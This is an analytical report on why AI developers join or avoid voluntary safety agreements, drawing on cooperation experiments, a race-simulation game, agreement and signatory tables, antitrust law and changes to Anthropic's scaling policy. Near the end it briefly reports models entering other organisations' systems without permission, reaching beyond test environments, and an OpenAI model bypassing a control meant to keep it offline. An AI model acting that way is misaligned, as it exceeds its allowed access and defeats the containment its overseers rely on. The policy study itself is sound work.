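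The experiment tested who joins but not whether members comply. Its organisation noticed and punished every breach, which no voluntary agreement among AI developers can do. The players were identical and had 20 rounds to learn. *The Choice of Institutions to Solve Cooperation Problems*, a survey of such experiments, lists a lack of opportunities to learn among the main barriers to adopting an institution, along with its costs and any remaining incentive to free ride. According to the survey, cooperation tends to be higher when groups choose their institution than when somebody imposes it, but many groups fail to adopt one and then often do badly.

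### Thresholds and modest targets in the laboratory

In *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund, 2015), each group of players voted on the minimum number of members an agreement needed, and then each player decided whether to join. In theory, players vote for whatever number is best for the group, and exactly that many join. The threshold worked well when the best outcome required everybody to join, but less well when it left some players outside, which fits the reluctance that Kosfeld and colleagues observed.

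When an agreement needs only some of the players, they also compete to stay out of it. In McEvoy's *Not It*, players could opt out of a coalition that did not need everyone, and they were more likely to rush to do so when free riding earned them more. A player who opts out first leaves the others to form the coalition. AI developers could do the same by announcing early that they will not sign.

Other results support the coalition models' pessimistic predictions. Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm found in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* that few players joined when members had to do whatever was best for the members jointly. Contrary to theory, asking less of each member did not attract more members. Cooperation did improve when each member proposed a minimum contribution and the lowest proposal became binding on all of them. This requirement was also modest, but the members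 had set it themselves. A common rule that developers negotiate may therefore attract more of them than an equally lenient one that somebody else drafted, although the experiment used students rather than firms.

### Catastrophe with a known or unknown threshold

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) studied contributions to prevent a shared disaster, whereas contributing brought a steady benefit in the experiments on organisations. Six students each received €40 and could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. If the account reached €120, they kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, each student lost the remaining money with a probability that depended on the treatment.

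| Chance of disaster if the group falls short | Each keeps if all pay a fair share | Each keeps on average if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

Self-interest predicts the failure at 10 percent, because paying makes everyone worse off on average. The result at 50 percent is more surprising. Most people dislike gambles and so should prefer a certain €20 to an even chance of €40 or nothing, yet nine groups out of ten fell short. Even at 90 percent, half the groups missed the target, although meeting it would have left each player €16 better off on average than if nobody had paid. The students could not talk to one another, so they had no way to agree on who would pay what.

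In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012), groups of ten players negotiated before deciding how many chips to contribute. Each player could contribute up to ten chips costing 10 cents each and ten costing €1 each. Every chip contributed returned 5 cents to each player. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, a catastrophe took €15 from everyone. In the negotiation, players could propose a group target and pledge an individual contribution, but neither was binding.

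When the threshold was fixed at 150 chips, groups usually averted the catastrophe. A fair share of 15 chips costs €6, far less than the €15 at stake, so a player who expects the others to contribute has good reason to contribute too. Making the loss uncertain, between €10 and €20, changed little. But cooperation collapsed when the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips.

This happens because an uncertain threshold turns the coordination game back into a prisoner's dilemma, as Barrett's theory of thresholds predicted. An expensive chip costs the player who contributes it €1 and returns 5 cents to that player. Once the group has reached 100, the chip also lowers the chance of losing €15 by one percentage point, which is worth another 15 cents. The player therefore gets back only 20 cents, although the chip is worth €2 to all ten players together.

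Players facing the uncertain threshold still set collective targets and made pledges, but then contributed much less than they had promised. In a later experiment, published in 2014, Barrett and Dannenberg narrowed the range of possible thresholds and found that cooperation recovered once the uncertainty was small enough. AI developers' situation is closer to the treatment in which pledges failed, but developers can revise their pledges as they learn more, while each group in the experiment contributed only once.

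### Players who differ in wealth and exposure

Two experiments changed who had the money or who stood to lose it. Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change in a public goods game*, used Milinski's game with a 50 percent chance of disaster. In the unequal groups, the computer made three players pay €4 in each of the first three rounds, leaving them with €28 each, while the other three paid nothing and still had €40 each. In half of the groups, players could announce non-binding pledges.

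| | Without pledges | With pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal groups | 5 of 10 succeeded | 7 of 10 succeeded |
| Unequal groups | 2 of 10 succeeded | 6 of 10 succeeded |

Inequality seems to have made success less likely, and pledges seem to have offset most of that effect. But with only ten groups in each condition, differences of this size could easily arise by chance. Five of the ten equal groups without pledges succeeded, compared with one in ten in Milinski's experiment at the same risk, perhaps partly because the computer had made everyone in the equal groups pay €2 in each of the first three rounds. Small changes in design can apparently change these rates a lot, so none of them is an estimate of how often real agreements succeed.

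Pledges helped in Tavoni's game but not in Barrett and Dannenberg's groups with an uncertain threshold. Tavoni's players knew that €120 was enough, so a pledge could reassure the others that their own money would not be wasted. When the threshold is uncertain, players are still tempted to contribute slightly less, even after making a pledge.

*Combined inequality in wealth and risk leads to disaster in the climate change game* (Burton-Chellew, May and West, 2013) varied players' risk of loss as well as their wealth. Groups did badly when the richer players were also less likely to suffer the loss, because the people best able to pay had the least reason to. The game did not allow side payments, so the others could not pay the richer players to contribute. An AI company with large resources and limited liability is in a similar position to those richer players.

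### Simulation games with AI specialists

Some evidence comes from people who know the subject but play a much looser game. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of the role-playing exercise Intelligence Rising, held between 2020 and 2024. Most sessions had 8 to 12 participants in four teams, two playing the governments of the United States and China and two playing technology companies. At least 39 sessions included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

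Only a few sessions produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly. In those sessions, the facilitator secretly asked each team whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with substantial research capacity chose to cheat. Companies talked to governments about safety while cutting corners on it themselves, and teams rarely gave priority to audits. Facilitators almost always offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to wait because of safety concerns, but no team took it. Agreements also suffered when the American presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican during the game, because other states no longer trusted them.

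These observations cannot show how often agreements form or fail. Facilitators filled in a record for only 17 of the 43 sessions. For the rest, the findings depend largely on the memories of three people who designed and ran the game and wrote the paper. Their rulings, along with dice rolls, also decided whether many of the teams' actions worked. Many participants came from circles already concerned about AI risk, and no sessions used different rules for comparison.

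The game's rules encourage racing. Each team has its own victory conditions, and the designers deliberately made companies outpace governments that fail to act early. Teams also tend to reach the most advanced AI on the last turn, when nobody can retaliate in a later round. The racing is therefore partly due to the game's design, and the cheating at the end is expected in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

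Games of this kind are more useful for finding moves that formal models leave out. In quite a few sessions, the side that was behind attacked the leader, often by hacking, to stop it from deploying its system. None of the coalition or race models lets a developer that has lost the race try to destroy the winner's lead.

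## Who has signed and who has refused, 2023 to 2026

AI companies and governments have made six main voluntary safety agreements since 2023. None of them limits how fast a developer may advance.

| Agreement | What signatories promise | Who signed | Major absentees | Penalty | Limit on speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (July 2023) | Testing before release, protection of models against theft, public reports, labels for AI-generated content | Seven companies at first, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI; 16 by July 2024 | xAI, Mistral, Chinese developers | None | No |
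| Seoul commitments (May 2024) | A published safety framework with risk thresholds | 16 companies at first, including the five above, xAI, Mistral and China's Zhipu; 20 later | Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Tencent | None | Only a halt if a company can't keep risk below its own threshold |
| Chinese industry commitments (December 2024) | Risk management, safety testing, data security, transparency | 17 Chinese companies at first, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu | Developers outside China | None | No |
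| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (July 2025) | Transparency, respect for copyright and, for the most capable models, risk assessment and safeguards | 26 companies by August 2025, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI; xAI signed only the safety chapter | Meta, Chinese developers | Fines under the EU's AI Act, which applies to non-signatories too | Only a halt if risk is unacceptable by a company's own criteria |
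| White House Accord (29 September 2026) | Internal controls, an internal check, an outside audit, board oversight | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Microsoft, Amazon, all developers outside the US | None | No |
| Paris Call (9 November 2026) | Common evaluations, outside testing, shutdown mechanisms, incident reports | Ten companies and six states at first | Google, Meta, xAI, the United States, China | None | No |

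Under the Seoul commitments and the EU code, when a company must halt depends on limits it sets for itself. A company that sees little danger can choose a limit it never expects to reach, so a clause that restricts a cautious company a lot may hardly restrict it at all. This helps explain how companies with very different risk preferences could sign the same text.

### The White House Accord

President Trump signed the Accord together with the chief executives of five companies and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it calls on companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

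- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

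The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although it allows that the measures may eventually become law. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. AI Central, an opinion blog critical of the Accord, counted 308 words in it and found no named auditors, deadlines or consequences for breaking it. In the three-lab race model, such an agreement does not slow the race.

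The signatories jointly said they signed because they believe each company is responsible for developing its technology safely and in a way that "builds trust with customers and the public" (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*). That belief gives each company a reason to be careful, but it doesn't explain why they needed a joint promise.

Nvidia's signature could matter more than the others because most AI developers need its chips. In the coalition models, members can draw outsiders into an agreement by withholding something they need, but the Accord contains no promise to withhold chips.

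### The Paris Call

Six weeks later, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia). Four civil society groups also signed.

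The Call is open to new signatories, and its membership may already have changed. The list that Government.nl published on 10 November adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, bringing the number of states to nine. It includes only nine companies because Sakana AI is missing. It is unclear whether Sakana AI withdrew or the Dutch government left it out by mistake.

The published wording also varies. In the version from Macron's office, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the parties call for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification. The Dutch version is the same, but the Canadian one omits verification. This omission is important because, in the race models, rivals can pace themselves only if they can check on one another.

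The signatories made three main commitments. They will build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format. They will comply with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised. They will also share information about serious incidents, and governments will provide confidential channels for whistleblowers.

Developers also promised to install mechanisms to pause or shut down their models, including during training and internal use, but did not say what level of risk would make them do so. Their promise to support outside testing applies "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and must fit existing practices, so a company that already allows some testing may not have to change anything.

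The commitment on standards has the strongest wording, because signatories promise "strict compliance". But it covers only standards that national authorities have set or recognised, so it requires nothing yet where there are none.

Incident reporting may demand more of governments, because many would have to build a reporting system. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 percent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

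Critics have focused on enforcement. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the Call sets no shared risk limits and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it lacks means of enforcement. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law and technology scholar at the University of Ottawa, told Global News (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*) that he did not object to the declaration's text but expected it to fail unless regulators followed it up.

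Several leaders explained their interest in the Call. Macron said that AI posed "real risks to our collective security". According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute and planned to make AI a leading priority of its G20 presidency in 2027. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, also favoured technical cooperation but stressed that states could monitor models in different ways.

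The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, though the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting. Neither Stanciuc nor BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports a reason from any of the four.

### Do undemanding agreements attract more members?

The coalition models mostly predict that many will join an agreement when members give up little, and few will when members give up a lot. Agreements between states seem to fit this at first. At the Paris summit of February 2025, 58 countries signed a general declaration on open and ethical AI, and The Brussels Times lists China among them. Six states, and later nine, joined the more specific Paris Call.

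But the two meetings are hard to compare. The first was a large international summit, while Macron brought together about 50 people for the second, including researchers and company executives. The Call had also been open for only a day when the Dutch government published its list.

The United Kingdom refused the 2025 declaration because the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not address national security, according to ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*. The Dutch list shows it as a later signatory of the Paris Call, which is more specific and covers cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. This is the opposite of what the models would predict. Britain had changed its prime minister in between, which may be the whole explanation. But a state that fears a particular danger also has little reason to join an agreement that does not cover it, so less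 demanding agreements do not always attract more members.

The United States signed neither text. At the 2025 summit, Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could hold the industry back. In terms of the coalition models, his government seems to have thought that restraint would do it more harm than good.

Who leads an agreement may also affect who signs it. Leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human oversight of advanced AI on 21 September 2026, but France did not sign, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. France hosted its own agreement seven weeks later.

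Company agreements fit the prediction less well. The EU code is probably the most demanding of the six agreements, yet it has the most signatories. This is partly because a company that refuses the code must still obey the AI Act, which allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company gains much less by staying out than it would in the coalition models. Also, many signatories are small firms that build no frontier models, so the demanding safety chapter doesn't apply to them.

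It is more informative to follow the same companies from one agreement to the next.

| Company | White House 2023 | Seoul 2024 | EU code 2025 | Accord 2026 | Paris Call 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
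| xAI | No | Yes | Safety chapter | Yes | No |
| Mistral | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

(A "no" does not always mean a refusal. xAI had only just launched in July 2023, and some companies may never have received an invitation to sign the Accord.)

Meta's choices fit the prediction best. It signed three agreements that carried no penalties but refused the EU code, which it said created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Google did the reverse in its last two decisions about European texts. It signed the EU code, despite warning that the code might slow AI development in Europe, but did not sign the less demanding Paris Call. Refusing the code, unlike refusing the Call, might have brought closer attention from the regulator.

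No company has had to decide whether to join an agreement that sets a real limit on development speed. The models predict that few would join one. The absence of such an agreement fits that prediction, but it could equally be because nobody has drafted one.

### Do the most worried companies sign the most demanding agreements?

The companies that voice the most concern about AI risk have signed the most agreements. In 2023, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Anthropic and OpenAI then joined all five agreements in the table, and Google joined four. Meta, whose chief AI scientist at the time dismissed such fears, joined three.

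xAI's record is less clear. Its founder, Elon Musk, called for a six-month pause in AI development in 2023, but xAI did not sign the Paris Call. It signed the safety chapter of the EU code and rejected the rest, which it considered harmful to innovation. That is what one would expect of a company that fears a catastrophe but objects to rules about copyright.

Mistral is a clearer exception, because it signed the Seoul commitments, the EU code and the Paris Call even though its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has compared belief in artificial general intelligence to religion. Seven companies are too few to separate the effect of concern from that of nationality, size or business model.

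Stated concern is also a poor measure of risk preference. A chief executive's warning about a catastrophe gives some indication of how likely they think it is, but the value of restraint depends on how much it would lower that probability. Suppose two chief executives express the same concern in public, both put the chance of a catastrophe at 10 percent, and each company would lose 100 units of value if it happened. One executive thinks restraint by their own company would lower the chance by 1 percentage point. The other expects rivals to carry on regardless and puts the reduction at 0.1 percentage points. If both companies are risk-neutral, restraint is worth 1 unit to the first and 0.1 units to the second.

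Companies can ask governments for stricter measures than they will adopt on their own. AI Central notes that Anthropic's chief executive had called for slower development earlier in September 2026, and that OpenAI had dropped its opposition to safety bills in California. Both companies then signed an Accord that required much less.

A developer could sincerely campaign for a binding law while refusing to slow down first and signing a weak agreement in the meantime. In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer loses a point by restraining itself alone and gains 2 points if a rule binds both developers. But a developer that cared nothing about safety and expected the campaign to fail could behave in the same way.

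### Other reasons to sign

Pressure from home governments partly explains which companies signed which agreements. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent signed the Chinese industry commitments but not the Seoul ones, though both ask companies to assess and manage risk. People from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent contributed to the World Internet Conference's report, whose co-leads came from Beijing and Cambridge. Chinese companies therefore seem willing to discuss frontier risks internationally, at least in a forum with strong Chinese participation.

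In Canada, the government and Cohere both signed the Paris Call. Global News reported that the government had announced a $1.6 billion investment in the company shortly beforehand. Nothing in the report suggests the money depended on Cohere's signature, but a company in this position has good reason to support its government's diplomacy.

American companies may have felt similar pressure when their president invited them to sign the Accord. The day after the signing, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer law, disclosed an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. It had been under way for weeks, according to AI Central, so some of these companies may have been especially keen to appear cooperative.

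Companies' decisions on the Paris Call matched those of their home governments less closely. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft signed it even though the United States did not. Black Forest Labs, which is German, and Domyn, which is Italian, also signed, though neither Germany nor Italy appears on the lists of signatories. The other three American companies in the table, Google, Meta and xAI, did not sign, in line with their government.

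Companies may also sign to protect their reputation. Infosecurity Magazine links the Accord's wording on hacking to incidents at three of the signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems without permission, while Meta and OpenAI had disclosed tests in which models reached beyond their test environments. A public promise of better controls could reassure customers, but that would have given Meta a reason to sign the Paris Call too.

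The simplest explanation for why the six companies signed the Accord is that it required little change. Deutscher reports that they had already adopted several of the practices, and AI Central claims they had adopted all of them. But existing controls can fail. Deutscher points out that the OpenAI model behind a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had bypassed a mechanism meant to keep it off the internet. If the Accord led companies to fix such controls, it would require more change than it seems to.

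Companies would sign easy agreements under any of the three explanations, or out of genuine concern, so the signatures are not evidence for one explanation over another. Joining an agreement that forced a company to delay a finished model would be better evidence, but still weak if its rivals were further behind and had nothing to release.

### Do large companies sign to burden smaller rivals?

Some critics think that leading companies promote safety rules because smaller rivals can't afford to follow them. The blog AI Central makes this charge against the Accord, arguing that the four layers describe what the leading laboratories already do and that the line about future laws is what they value most. If Congress copied the Accord, the signatories would already comply, while smaller companies and developers of open-weight models (which anyone can download) would have to build everything from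 scratch. The blog adds that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson has described the laboratories' safety campaign as an attempt to build a moat around their business.

The economic reasoning behind the charge is sound. Suppose audits and an internal safety team add $5 million a year to a developer's expenses, whatever its size. That is 0.05 percent of revenue for a company with sales of $10 billion and 10 percent for one with sales of $50 million. The large company might welcome the rule even if it thought the danger was negligible, because the rule would cost it little and might drive out a competitor. A company with this motive gains from an agreement's harm to outsiders rather than from the lower hazard that benefits members in the coalition models.

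There are several reasons to doubt that frontier developers support safety rules in order to crush small rivals. The Accord places obligations only on its signatories, and it addresses companies with frontier models rather than every small developer. In 2025, Anthropic endorsed a Californian law whose heaviest duties apply only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, an exemption that a company trying to crush small rivals would have opposed.

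Smaller companies have also signed safety agreements. The Paris Call's signatories include Black Forest Labs, Domyn and Synthesia, along with Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models. The Call's text acknowledges the danger of users removing the safeguards from such models, but it also urges preserving the benefits of open-weight development. Meta, one of the largest companies in the industry, refused to sign either the EU code or the Call.

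Some companies may still have this motive, and a company can want both safety and an advantage over its rivals. Companies' positions on the details of future laws should be better evidence of their motives. Those that mainly fear a catastrophe are likely to accept exemptions for developers whose models are too weak to cause one, while those that mainly want protection from competition are likely to oppose exemptions, or to push for requirements that do little for safety but that only large companies can meet.

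### How competition law discourages an agreement to slow down

Rival AI companies that agreed to delay their models could break antitrust law, even if they did it for safety. Like a cartel that cuts its output, they would leave customers with fewer products to choose from.

The US Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts treat some conduct, such as price fixing, as illegal in every case. They judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. Felstead thinks a joint pause triggered by dangerous capabilities might be the most useful safety measure available, but that a court could easily see it as a restriction of output.

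Even under the rule of reason, safety may be a weak defence. In 1978, a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court rejected the argument because the legal test is whether an agreement harms competition, not whether competition is desirable. AI companies would be making a similar argument if they defended a pause by saying that their race was dangerous.

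One company can slow down on its own without legal difficulty, because the Sherman Act's ban on restraints of trade applies only to agreements. Felstead illustrates the difference with OpenAI's charter, in which the company promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. A promise only to stop competing could count as OpenAI's own decision. Assisting the other project would presumably require that project's consent, which could turn the promise into an agreement to restrict output.

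The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some protection under American antitrust law. Courts judge such research under the rule of reason, and companies that lose a case may have to pay only the actual damages rather than triple that amount. But the act excludes agreements that restrict output, so a joint pause would not qualify.

Companies also have less official guidance since the Department of Justice and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. Ferguson voted against the withdrawal, which suggests some sympathy for clearer rules, but his view that the safety campaign shields established companies from competition is unlikely to encourage companies to propose a pause.

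Companies seem to take the legal risk seriously. Anthropic asked regulators, in a 2024 submission to the US government, to say what kinds of safety coordination the law permits. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the possibility of a legal case can deter companies even when they would probably win. He suggests this fear may also be why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's public models in a joint exercise in 2025. A wish to protect trade secrets would explain that equally well.

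The structure of the Seoul commitments fits competition law. Each company chose its own thresholds and promised to halt its own work if it couldn't meet them, so rivals never had to agree on how fast to develop AI. A common rule would slow a race more, since each company would know the others were slowing down too, but it would also look more like a cartel.

The law is a less convincing explanation for the lack of a limit in the Accord. The signatories met the president, and they could have asked his Department of Justice to review a proposed agreement and say whether it intended to challenge it. That review would not have protected them from lawsuits by customers. Trump had also resisted calls for new AI safety rules, and at least some of the companies probably did not want a limit. Any of these reasons would have been enough to keep a limit out of the text.

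Felstead proposes that Congress allow joint restrictions on output when companies can link them to a specific risk, such as a newly discovered dangerous capability. The restrictions would be temporary, transparent and open to review. The change would remove a legal obstacle for companies that already want to slow down together, but it would not give others a reason to join.

The governments that signed the Paris Call did not promise to pass laws limiting the speed of AI development, and competition law does even less to explain why. Companies that merely obeyed such laws would not have been conspiring with one another.

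## Whether signatories keep their promises

A developer can fail to keep a safety promise by leaving the agreement, by breaking the promise while still a member, or by weakening the promise until it requires little. The coalition models focus on leaving, but open departures are hard to find among AI agreements. The closest case is Sakana AI's unexplained absence from a later list of Paris Call signatories. A company gains little by leaving an agreement that has no penalties, because it can remain a signatory and ignore the terms or rewrite the ones it controls.

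### How companies scored on the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, assessed how well the 16 companies that had signed the 2023 White House commitments kept them. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company shares safety information with the government, and searched what each company had published up to the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 76 percent of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

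OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, followed by Anthropic at 80, Google at 77 and Microsoft at 73. The average was about 53 percent. Apple came last with 13 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices were already closer to the commitments. If so, part of their scores reflects what they would have done anyway.

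Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Eleven of the 16 scored zero and none met all three indicators, so the average cannot exceed 21 percent. The paper gives the average as 17 percent in one place and 22.9 percent in another, but only the lower figure fits these results. Companies also did badly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, with an average of 34 percent. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had arrangements to share non-public information with the government.

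The highest average, 92 percent, was for labelling AI-generated content. But half the companies made no audio or image models, so they mostly got the credit automatically. The other half averaged 84 percent. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps companies advertise them.

These scores measure what companies disclose, which can differ from what they do. A zero means the researchers did not find sufficient public evidence. Only one of the eight commitments involved publishing anything, and a company may have good reason not to describe how it guards its model weights. A company could therefore score poorly despite keeping its promises, or score 100 for publishing excellent policies that it ignored.

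The method can also be too generous, because companies get credit for constructive steps even when their other conduct contradicts those steps. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did to meet each commitment, for example six months after making it, in a form that outsiders can verify.

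### The Seoul commitments

The Seoul signatories promised to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit of February 2025. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with such frameworks in its 2025 comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. That left eight of the 20 signatories without one. xAI had only a draft by the summit and published its finished framework in August.

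A company could keep its promise by publishing a weak framework. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries, and the scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A low score does not mean a company broke its promise, because the Seoul text did not require companies to meet those criteria.

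It is harder to tell whether companies follow the frameworks they publish. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and publishing details of the model's safety testing only weeks later. Google said it was honouring its commitments. The Seoul text commits companies to transparency but sets no deadline after a release, so it could not settle the dispute.

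### How Anthropic changed its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best-documented case of a company weakening a promise. The first version, from September 2023, tied each level of dangerous capability to a set of safeguards. If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would pause training more powerful models. Many of the company's supporters described this as a commitment to pause, as do Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

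Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) removed the pledge when it took effect in February. The policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide measures on its own. It promises instead to publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it does not regard as hard commitments, and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Outside experts must review a risk report if it covers highly capable models and the public version leaves out important information.

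The policy attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

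This is the reasoning of the coordination game, in which restraint by one developer alone protects nobody. That reasoning is weaker if each company creates its own hazard, as in the three-lab race model, where one lab's restraint still lowered the risk.

Anthropic (2026), the announcement of the new version, gave other reasons besides competition. It said that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had acted slowly, and that some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company alone. For the last point, it cited a RAND report that described security against the most capable state hackers as currently unachievable. But the company also credited the old policy with some success. The policy had pushed Anthropic to build filters against weapons-related requests, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months.

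Anthropic had made smaller changes earlier. In October 2024, it lengthened the interval between its full assessments from three months to six. In March 2025, it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before its models reached the level below. In May 2025, the month it first put one of its security standards into effect, it narrowed that standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that such insiders mattered little to the threats the standard addressed. Each change may have been reasonable, but a company that writes, interprets and amends its own promise can keep it while doing less.

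In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic had basically given up on hard commitments and would rely on arguments that the company itself found reasonable. But he also thought it was more honest to withdraw a promise openly than to break it silently later.

Critics disagreed with Anthropic about what it had promised. The forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by an insider who had pushed for the change, pointed out that earlier versions had always allowed revision if other developers made no similar commitments. The author accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving a different impression. A critic replied in the comments that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Anthropic weakened its promise as written, but for anyone who had relied on its employees' statements, it broke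 one.

The new policy may already face a test. Version 3.0 treats a model as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In November 2026, METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had probably already crossed its threshold.

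Under its old approach, Anthropic would have had to pause if it crossed a threshold without the required safeguards. Now it must delay only in certain situations that depend on its rivals. A July 2026 revision adds that the company would "strongly consider pausing" in other situations, but leaves that decision entirely to Anthropic.

### Safeguards that depend on what rivals do

A year earlier, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had tied each company's safeguards to its rivals' conduct.

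| Company | Condition | Consequence | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (April 2025) | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may relax its own safeguards | It must confirm that the danger has changed, say so publicly, judge that overall risk will not rise much and stay more protective than the rival |
| Google DeepMind (February 2025) | Other developers do not adopt similar measures | Google DeepMind may not adopt some measures either | No minimum stated |
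| Anthropic (February 2026) | Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one | It must delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk | The duty ends once it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic (February 2026) | Every rival with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument | It must match their level of safety, and delay if necessary | It needs strong evidence about all of them |

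OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's clauses let them do less when their rivals are careless, while Anthropic's clauses oblige it to do more when it is ahead or when its rivals are careful. The difference may be small in practice, because Anthropic has no duty to delay when neither condition holds.

A clause of this kind can protect a cautious company, for the same reason that retaliation can sustain restraint in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. If a company restrains itself only as long as its rival does, it avoids being the only one to hold back, and its rival has more reason to be careful than it would under an unconditional promise.

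With more developers, the same clause can lead all of them to give up their safeguards. Suppose there are six. The first is careless whatever the others do. The second gives up its safeguards once it sees one careless rival, the third once it sees two, and so on. All six end up careless, although the other five would have stayed careful if the first had. But if the second developer gave up only after seeing two careless rivals, the other five would all stay careful. A change in one developer's tolerance can therefore determine whether most of the group keeps its safeguards, even if the others' tolerance stays the same.

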